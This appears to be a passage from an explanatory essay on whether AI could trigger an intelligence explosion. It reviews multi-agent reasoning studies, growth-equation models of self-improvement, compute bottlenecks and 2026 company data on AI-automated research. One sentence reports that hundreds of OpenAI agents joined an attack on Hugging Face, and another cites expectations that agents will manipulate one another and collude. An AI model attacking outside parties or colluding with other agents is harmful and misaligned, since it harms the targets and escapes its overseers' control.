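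In another experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, by rewarding only correct answers and correct layout. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%, and its reasoning began to show more self-questioning and internal disagreement, although neither was rewarded. They also prepared small models for this training using the same problems and correct answers, presented to some models as dialogues between several characters and to others as a single voice reasoning alone. The table gives their approximate accuracy afterwards.

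| Model | Training step | Started on dialogues | Started on a single voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

The Qwen model that had not first been trained on dialogues eventually matched the one that had, and it developed conversational patterns as it improved.

These experiments are good evidence that something in this style of reasoning helps, but it is much less clear that the something is social. Kim and colleagues count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, but a person who says this while adding up a bill has only noticed a mistake. The steering result is ambiguous in the same way. Strengthening the surprise feature doubled accuracy, yet conversational features picked at random beat non-conversational ones by only about four percentage points. Most of the gain therefore seems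 to come from the surprise feature, which may work by prompting the model to recheck its work. However, the researchers found that only a small part of the gain came through the checking and backtracking they had counted, so double-checking may not explain all of it.

The training comparison leaves a similar doubt. In the printed sample dialogue, the characters make a mistake, notice it and recalculate, whereas the single voice gets the right answer the first time and confirms it. Models trained on dialogues may have learned to recover from mistakes rather than to converse. A fairer comparison would include a single voice that makes mistakes and corrects them.

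The count of voices is even less reliable. The researchers tested the judging model on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it estimated the number of speakers well. But those transcripts had several speakers, so the test didn't measure how many voices the model would count in the notes of one careful person who keeps changing her mind.

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a model's reasoning is a discussion among many minds or one mind imagining a discussion. Evans and colleagues go further, saying that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard problems. The interventions used small models and mostly tested them on a number puzzle. For the two large models, the link between conversation and accuracy is statistical.

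### Many voices under one owner

Infobae's *Nadie los programó para debatir* (2026), a Spanish-language article on this research, concludes that the debates disprove the old picture of a lone artificial mind rising by itself, and that the intelligence explosion will not happen at a single point. Even if the debates are real, this doesn't follow, because a single system could debate internally and still have no rivals.

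Belief in the singularity never required a machine with a single inner voice. Vinge expected a truly superhuman intelligence to be a "Society of Mind", a phrase from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described the mind as a collection of interacting agents. Good imagined a machine made of overlapping groups of artificial nerve cells. Both views are compatible with everything Kim and colleagues found.

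The finding may even favour the single system. If good reasoning needs a debate, and one model can produce every side of it, the model's owner has less need of other companies' models or of people. DeepSeek-R1 produced its five voices on the chemistry problem without help from another model or a person.

Only independent rivals with comparable power can limit what an AI company can do. The many voices a model may contain don't limit the company, and neither do a million copies of the model if the company runs them all. Chan and colleagues' millions of artificial researchers would be a huge society by headcount, but they could all belong to one developer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face the month before. The agents coordinated through messages, but they all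 ran on one company's systems.

Evans and colleagues seem to recognise the danger. They write that no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself, and they want public and private AI systems to check one another. That advice makes sense only if such a concentration could form, so it is hard to dismiss a dominant system as a technology that may never exist.

The sixth step, that the society will include both humans and AIs, has little support of its own. The history shows that people gained by joining with other people, and the study shows that a model gained from voices it generated itself, but neither shows that a society of agents would do better with human members. People are part of it now, since they own the machines and give them most of their tasks. Whether they would stay useful depends on how human-AI teams perform as the AI improves.

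### Could the society explode as a whole?

Evans and colleagues say that the intelligence explosion "is already here", but they use the term for any new level of social organisation. It includes the spread of writing, which took thousands of years. Their argument neither predicts nor rules out the much faster explosion that the term usually refers to.

An intelligence explosion could also happen in a society of agents. Agents could do research that leads to better agents, and a developer that improves a model can replace every copy in a day. Human societies can't spread advances this way, because every child has to learn to read from the beginning. The economy-wide growth Hanson describes could therefore become an explosion too, if the gains from each round of research were large enough.

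*Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian article about an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, reports his more cautious estimate that the number of agents could grow a thousandfold by 2030 and a billionfold within a decade. Genewein lists coordination among agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new designs and recursive self-improvement. He thinks greater speed and numbers might be enough to produce some forms of superintelligence. But he also expects agents in large groups to lose effort in coordination, pass errors along, manipulate one another and collude.

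In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Naam is more sceptical. He distinguishes solving many problems quickly from solving harder ones. He finds that extra agents help a good deal with the first, but that on harder problems the gains shrink very fast and may stop altogether. Models that predict an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains than experiments have found. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's AI models would keep making breakthroughs, though he admits that the data are limited.

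Adding agents to a group improves its accuracy less when the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they are copies of one model and all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, the same as a single agent. Real groups fall somewhere in between. Agents can also talk each other out of right answers, a problem that *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) calls "blind conformity" and tries to reduce by regulating how the agents in a debate relate to one another.

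Naam's argument is strongest against a society whose members stay the same. Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, wasn't sure how much the limits on swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving steadily. If agents speed up that improvement even a little, the society gains better members as well as more of them. Naam answers that improving the models also has diminishing returns, so the disagreement depends on how large those returns are.

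A society of humans and machines could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* accepts that a distributed superintelligence already exists, in the form of millions of models and agents that together can do what none of them can alone. The paper calls this form dangerous, largely because the systems are already widespread and mostly outside anyone's control. Rules for a few leading laboratories would not cover these systems.

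The essay seems to have drawn no published rebuttal so far, and its authors have not answered these objections in print. From what they have written, they would probably say that the internal debates were only one illustration of a much broader pattern, and that a crowd of identical copies is a badly designed society. They already call for specialised roles, hierarchy and structured disagreement, which would make the agents' mistakes less alike. They might add that no system advances alone, since even the largest company depends on customers, suppliers, courts and a constant supply of human knowledge.

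The reply about design is good, and developers can test it by comparing varied groups of agents with identical ones. The reply about dependence is true of every company today, but it wouldn't be true of a company whose agents could do its suppliers' work and produce the knowledge it needs. The essay gives no reason to think this can't happen.

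## The mathematics of runaway self-improvement

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, tried to calculate the timetable that Good's argument lacked. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once artificial computer scientists matched human ones in number, progress would go twice as fast and the cost would halve in two years. Cheaper machines would then allow more artificial scientists, which would shorten the halving time again.

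Ord retells the idea in the simpler form that Chalmers used, in which AI researchers think faster on faster computers, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, speed would reach infinity after 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years. With a month to go, though, speed would have doubled only five times, to 32 times its starting value, and infinitely many doublings would have to fit into the last month.

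Solomonoff's own model also included money. He calculated that if people spent enough each year to buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, the artificial community would become infinite after 4.6 years. A tenth of that spending gave 11.1 years, and a hundredth gave 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold made the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth came from falling costs.

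Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down before that point. He instead predicted only that scientific capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. He was least confident in his assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since earlier price declines had already required several new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

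Moravec (1999), who had imagined moving a mind into a machine layer by layer, built a similar model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. It assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, much as it had for decades. If computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Hanson (1999), in a mailing-list reply titled *Re*, quotes a comment by Hal Finney, a programmer who had published similar mathematics. Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. His objection concerns the size of one number in a more general equation.

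### The growth equation

The equation dA/dt = kA^p models self-improvement, where A is some measure of AI capability and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k scales that speed, and the exponent p determines how much a gain in capability speeds up further gains. When p is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, so growth is exponential. Doubling A less than doubles the speed when p is below 1 and more than doubles it when p is above 1.

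The table starts with A = 1 and k = 1 per year.

| Year | A when p = 0.8 | A when p = 1 | A when p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The last column follows from a formula in Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. If the exponent p = (n + 1)/n, then A = (n/(n − t))^n after t years, which becomes infinite in year n. An exponent of 1.2 gives n = 5. Moravec had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity, and then found that any exponent above 1 eventually produces one. With p = 1.01, A becomes infinite in year 100.

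The three curves differ in how their doubling times change. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. With p = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. With p = 1.2, each takes 87% as long as the last, and the shrinking intervals add up to five years. Solomonoff's halving intervals correspond to p = 2.

A smaller k would only slow the growth. If k were 0.1 per year, the third curve would become infinite in year 50 instead of year 5. Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty doesn't specify p, so it isn't enough to tell these curves apart.

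### Where p comes from

Recent models take p from research economics. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how a stock of technology grows when people work on it. Applied to AI, A is the efficiency of the software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much work. The derivation has three steps:

1. Progress depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on how far the technology has already come: dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β), where δ is a constant.
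2. If AI systems as good as human researchers do all the research, the supply of labour is the number of chips, C, multiplied by their efficiency. So L = C × A.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β). If the number of chips stays constant, this is the growth equation, with p = 1 + λ − β.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams may chase the same idea, so twice as many researchers usually produce less than twice as much. If λ is 0.7, they produce about 1.6 times as much. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once efficiency has quadrupled, the same number of researchers improves it at half the original percentage rate.

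| λ | β | p | Growth with AI researchers and constant compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Reaches infinity, as in Solomonoff's simplified case |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Reaches infinity |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Slower than exponential |

An explosion therefore requires λ to be larger than β. With a constant number of human researchers, λ drops out and p is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. Thorstad's historical evidence shows only that β is above zero, which nearly all the modellers accept.

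Researchers can compare λ and β without measuring each one separately, because when technology grows at a steady rate, the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of both growth rates. Some researchers estimate that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, others ten times. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If staff measures effort, these figures put λ/β anywhere from 1 to 3.3. If chips do, it could be as low as 0.9. The existing data are therefore compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown.

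Even a ratio well above 1 would not establish an intelligence explosion, because in this derivation the AI researchers become cheaper to run and so more numerous, but no individual system becomes more intelligent. Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Nobody has yet produced a satisfactory model of that process.

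### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Raising A to a power is a convenient way to write the equation. Ord thinks modellers have overlooked a side effect of this form, which is that every curve that rises faster than an exponential also reaches infinity at a definite date. If dA/dt is instead proportional to A multiplied by its logarithm, growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A remains finite at every date.

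Kurzweil preferred this kind of curve. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, he found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He believed doubly exponential growth was already visible in the long-run data on technology. In his formula, A can be read as the number of AI researchers, each of whom becomes somewhat more productive as the community grows. Total progress is then A multiplied by a slowly rising output per researcher.

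A curve that never becomes infinite can still be steeper than one that does. Starting at A = 1, Moravec's version of the formula gives about 595 after two years, compared with 13 for the curve with p = 1.2. After four years it gives about 2 followed by 23 zeros, compared with 3,125. The curve with p = 1.2 overtakes it only in the last fraction of a millisecond before becoming infinite in year 5. These numbers are not forecasts, but they show that whether a curve has a mathematical singularity is a poor guide to danger.

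In the continuous equation, Kurzweil's curve is a narrow special case, and slightly stronger diminishing returns would produce slower growth. Ord argues that growth of this general kind becomes the normal case once a model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

### Why the generation time matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a real feedback loop works in steps. Ord compares it to a microphone placed 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. In AI research the equivalent delay, called the generation time, can be months or years.

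Ord proved that capability reaches infinity in finite time only if two conditions both hold. The Zeno condition, which he named after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps, requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The boundlessness condition requires the gains in capability to add up to more than any fixed limit.

A loop can fail to meet the Zeno condition even though its generation times shrink towards zero. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. A million generations would take 14.4 years, but the total has no upper limit, so only finitely many generations fit before any given date. In Ord's example, each generation multiplies A by 2^A, yet A is still finite on every date.

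Self-improvement is not boundless in the "fizzle" that Yudkowsky described, where an AI's improvement is only the logarithm of the work it invests. Investing 1,000 units of work returns 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If each round ran faster than the last, the AI would reach its limit sooner, but the limit would be the same.

Surprisingly little growth is enough to meet both conditions. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the generations together take about 101 years. If the nth generation also gains only 1/n, the total gain over that time is infinite, even though each gain is smaller than the last.

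If each generation takes at least some minimum time, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, but it can still grow faster than exponentially. Suppose each generation lasts six months and raises capability from A to A + A². Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after three years, more than 10 trillion. The continuous version of the same rule becomes infinite after six months, when the stepped version has only doubled. The usual equation can therefore be badly wrong whenever it predicts that capability will double faster than developers can produce a new system.

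That gives a rough test of how far to trust the equation. On the curve with p = 1.2, the doubling time falls to three months shortly after the start of year 4, when A has risen a little more than a hundredfold. If a generation took three months, the equation might describe growth up to about that point, but not the later rise to infinity.

Ord thinks generation time very likely has a minimum. An AI might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but such quick loops affect only a small part of AI research and would soon run out of improvements. Designing a better pre-training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He sketches a plausible course in which growth first speeds up as automation shortens the generations. For example, if each generation raises capability by 50%, shortening it from a year to three months raises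 annual growth from 1.5-fold to about fivefold. Growth would then settle into a faster exponential when generations can't get any shorter, and level off as the remaining improvements run out.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar limit from a model based on reproduction. Its reproduction number compares how much a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity with how much harder further research becomes. A small lead grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. More money or computing power speeds up this growth only to a point. If the reproduction number is 2 and the cycle takes six months, a lead can at most double every six months, however much research the developer does in that time. As research gets harder, the number can fall back below 1, so a burst of self-amplification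 can end without outside intervention.

Modellers who use the continuous equation could accept nearly all of this, because they only need the equation to fit part of the rise. Ord's result matters more for interpreting the evidence. If monthly growth rates went from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern, growth would keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity, though many modellers would see those rates as the start of a curve that does reach it. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because, as Ord points out, if AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

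### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The derivation of p includes labour as the only research input. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a company that suddenly gains a million artificial researchers doesn't gain any chips for experiments. Progress can still accelerate if the researchers can make do with fewer experiments by thinking harder about each one, but otherwise most of them will be waiting for results.

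Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much the other can add. If σ is 0.5 and both inputs have equal weight, multiplying the number of researchers by ten while computing stays constant raises effective research by 82%. Multiplying it by a thousand raises effective research by just under 100%, a limit that no number of researchers can reach.

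Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a software-only explosion, in which the stock of chips stays the same:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one that λ must be larger than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, computing's share of the research effort weakens the effect of labour. With λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 and a share of one half, λ counts for only 0.35, and there is no explosion.
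- If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from spending by four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, that suggests they could substitute one for the other. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

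Their first model compared the number of employees with total research computing and gave a σ of 2.58, which means the two are strong substitutes. The second counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest model. As models grew, each such experiment needed more computing, and its price rose faster than wages. This model gave a σ of −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore support an explosion or rule one out, depending on what counts as an experiment.

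Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two models. The first has better data behind it, but if it were correct, adjusting for the size of the companies' AI models should not have changed the result. Instead, the result changed completely. That is a good reason to distrust the figure of 2.58, though it doesn't show that the other figure is right.

The data are weak in any case. The employee counts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The figures for research computing are the weakest. According to one press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs only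 10%. The two estimates may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, both values of σ could be wrong.

The most important unknown may be how well researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can support a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems are no better at such predictions than people. If AI systems kept improving at them, the number of useful experiments would grow without new chips, which would ease the bottleneck. But some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, and only a large experiment will reveal the failure.

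Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who call the earlier findings on substitution inconclusive. They study how much a given gain in AI capability raises research productivity, whatever the mechanism, so they don't need to choose a formula for how researchers and computing combine. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many tests. They find that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself without more people or chips. They estimate, very roughly, that the real figure since the arrival of coding agents has been 9%.

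Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 15%, that roughly doubles productivity, which is enough to keep efficiency doubling at the same pace. At the estimated 9% a point, research becomes only about 1.5 times as productive, and the process slows down. But the 15% threshold corresponds to a λ/β of about 1. If the ratio were 2, the threshold would fall below 8%, and 9% would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain their inputs are, and they think the feedback is getting stronger.

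They also describe bottlenecks that need not involve chips. Suppose AI training has two parts that cost the same, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they made that part free, training would still cost half as much as before. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI learned to improve the other part. However, better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. That loop could eventually relieve a shortage of computing, but it is slower than a change in software.

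### What researchers would have to measure

Estimating p requires a measure of A, and the choice of measure can change the apparent shape of the curve. Chess programs have improved linearly in rating points but exponentially in their odds of beating a given opponent, because every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. Ord warns that some measures can become infinite without any great leap in intelligence. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite once it stops making mistakes on a particular kind of task.

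Once researchers have a measure, they need to estimate λ/β, which requires data on how fast software efficiency and research effort are growing inside the companies. Since 2024, outsiders have had little reliable information on the computing behind new models. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend running AI systems as researchers, as opposed to paying people or running experiments. The companies could publish these figures as shares of their spending.

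A company could best measure σ by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, which would be cheaper, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both, which would be cheaper still. The managers' answers would be informed guesses. A separate randomised trial could give some researchers a more capable model than others to measure how much each step in capability adds to their work.

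Measurements inside one company could miss a feedback loop that runs through several. In Burtsev's model, improvements that laboratories copy from one another can amplify themselves across the industry even when no single laboratory has a reproduction number above 1. He would also measure how readily improvements pass between organisations, and what fraction of them survive testing and training to reach the next system.

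Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their current generation time, or how long their loops take, especially pre-training and the later stage in which models learn from automatically checked answers. The form of growth depends on how quickly the generation time is falling and how far it can fall, so the current figure isn't enough. A company could learn more by recording how long each step takes, because automation will shorten some steps, such as writing code, far more than others, such as training runs.

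Even with good data, it will be hard to measure the exponent precisely enough to predict long-term growth. With k = 1 and a starting value of 1, exponents of 0.95, 1 and 1.05 give capabilities of 2.65, 2.72 and 2.79 after a year, differences that no existing test of AI could reliably detect. After ten years, they give about 3,300, 22,000 and a million.

Measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether growth would reach infinity, because that depends on how the loop behaves at levels of capability nobody has yet observed. Ord argues that finding p above 1 today would be only limited evidence for an explosion, since later bottlenecks could lower p below 1, just as later breakthroughs could raise it above 1 if it were below today. The same measurements would be much more useful for predicting the next two or three generations of AI systems, which is probably as far ahead as a company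 or government could plan.

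## What measurements of AI research show about the feedback loop

During 2026 the leading AI companies began publishing figures on how much their own models contribute to building the next ones. In an intelligence explosion, faster research would have to produce models that speed up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. Most of the published figures do not measure this, though commentators often cite them as evidence about an explosion. A company could let AI write nearly all its code and still release models no sooner, because its staff spend the saved time waiting for training runs. Research could also become twice as fast and then stay at that pace for years.

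Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* distinguishes a closed loop, in which models keep producing new models, from a self-amplifying one, in which each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last. Fully automating AI research would close the loop, but progress could still continue at a steady pace for years.

### How much of the work AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Naam, the sceptic about large swarms of agents, notes that Anthropic's chart shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none autonomously.

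Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and an outside panel might have drawn the line between leading and assisting elsewhere. A share of this kind can also rise sharply while the underlying ability improves steadily. Few ten-year-olds are taller than 150 centimetres and most thirteen-year-olds are, though hardly any of them grew unusually fast. If many research tasks were slightly too hard for Claude in February, a modest improvement could have enabled it to handle a quarter of them by August.

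According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that works under human direction and can do clearly specified research jobs, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, their total running time had been less than the total hours of human labour. High-level planning still made up very little of what they produced.

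However, an hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time. OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent succeeded. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. Naam finds in the same data that agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time even on tasks of less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they succeed unaided 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than those for the whole period.

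On METR's coding tests, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people three hours. Naam estimates four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at the same success rate, 16 times the figure from inside the company. He infers that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest.

The true gap may be smaller. The tasks differ, as Naam acknowledges, and a researcher may step in to change the goal or save time as well as to rescue a failing agent. The data also stop in July. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from about $150 in July to about $600 in late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the 15-minute figure mostly describes weaker models.

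An independent test also found agents better at engineering than at judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show that an agent can finish a project without finding anything its field would accept. That weakness would not be visible in a count of code or agent hours.

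### Whether research has sped up

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains why public benchmarks can't measure the feedback loop. On CORE-Bench, for example, a model has to rerun the code and data from a published paper and get the same results. AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. This progress shows that they can do a necessary part of research, but it doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

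Figures from inside the companies are more relevant but hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review then became the constraint. If writing code takes up half of a project and AI makes only that half eight times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

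Surveys also ask researchers how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic staff surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, estimated a speed-up of about four times. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated between 1.4 and 2 times. People are poor judges of this. In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed they had worked faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but nobody has shown that people now judge their own speed-up more accurately.

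In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This does not rule out a smaller speed-up, or a large one that had not yet been sustained.

Later evidence points to a bigger effect. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report on Anthropic's internal data that describes an acceleration in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the result because the report relies on Anthropic's private measure of capability and unpublished data. But METR is a more credible source than Anthropic because it does not sell AI models.

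Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025, which in his view largely meets the company's own definition of recursive self-improvement. The wording "could be" is cautious, and Woodhouse made a video on the subject for The Midas Project, a group that campaigns on AI. The statement need not contradict the Opus 5.5 system card, because the pace might have doubled only briefly.

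Other companies have made similar claims. *2027*, a post on The Random Archivist's personal blog, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up training and release. The same post reports that OpenAI has rated a newer model, Astra 6.2, as High for AI self-improvement. That rating is about what the model can do, so even if the post is right, it is little evidence of how fast OpenAI's research is going.

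### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

Even if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, that could be a one-time increase. It would be part of an intelligence explosion only if the resulting models increased the pace again.

Naam calculated in September that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. He relied on OpenAI's data on short tasks, diminishing returns to AI research, the exponentially growing money and computing it consumes, and the absence of any sign that progress was accelerating. METR's report on Anthropic weakens the last of these. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, and he points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

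Cunningham and colleagues put the loop much closer to the threshold. They calculate that research productivity rises 9% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the loop needs 15%. The 9% comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not established that AI helped engineers at all. If AI has since made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but even that figure leaves the loop below the threshold.

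Other estimates of the total speed-up, put through the same calculation, give very different answers.

| Speed-up since February 2025 | Gain per index point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of METR's survey) | 2.1% | About 7 times too weak |
| 2 times (high end of METR's survey) | 4.4% | About 3.4 times too weak |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | About 1.7 times too weak |
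| Roughly 10 times | 15% | Just self-sustaining |

On this scale, Naam's range would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. If the pace had doubled mostly because of AI, that would suggest a larger increase, though still far less than tenfold.

The calculation has several weaknesses, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction. The fourfold figure is a self-assessment, and it concerns Mythos Preview, not the model that scores 16 points higher. It may also describe engineering better than research as a whole, which includes waiting for experiments, and correcting for that would make the loop look weaker.

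However, 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that the effect was probably growing over the period it covers. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. This is the most serious objection to using the average as reassurance about 2027.

The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how much progress a given growth in research effort has produced, and the estimates of this are largely from 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster but software is improving no faster, a given growth in effort produces less progress than before, and the threshold should be higher.

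Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to produce large gains. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimated that algorithmic progress cut the computing needed for the largest pre-training runs 2.5-fold a year, but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. If this pattern were extreme, improving algorithms while the chips stayed the same would eventually bring no further gains. An intelligence explosion driven only by software would then stall until the company built more data centres.

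Parker Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, described its calibration as very loose and a first draft in a 2026 research note for METR. They found no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose model Noahpinion summarises, consider an explosion less likely because ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Nearly all the modellers accept that premise but disagree about how much harder ideas are getting to find.

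The loop could also accelerate without improving everything AI does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making a training program run faster, from broad ones that matter across the economy. Software can improve quickly where it can easily check its own answers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to progress at AI research as it has at mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to a claimed solution of one of the field's most famous open problems. He thinks both fields reward persistence in trying ideas that people have not had time to explore.

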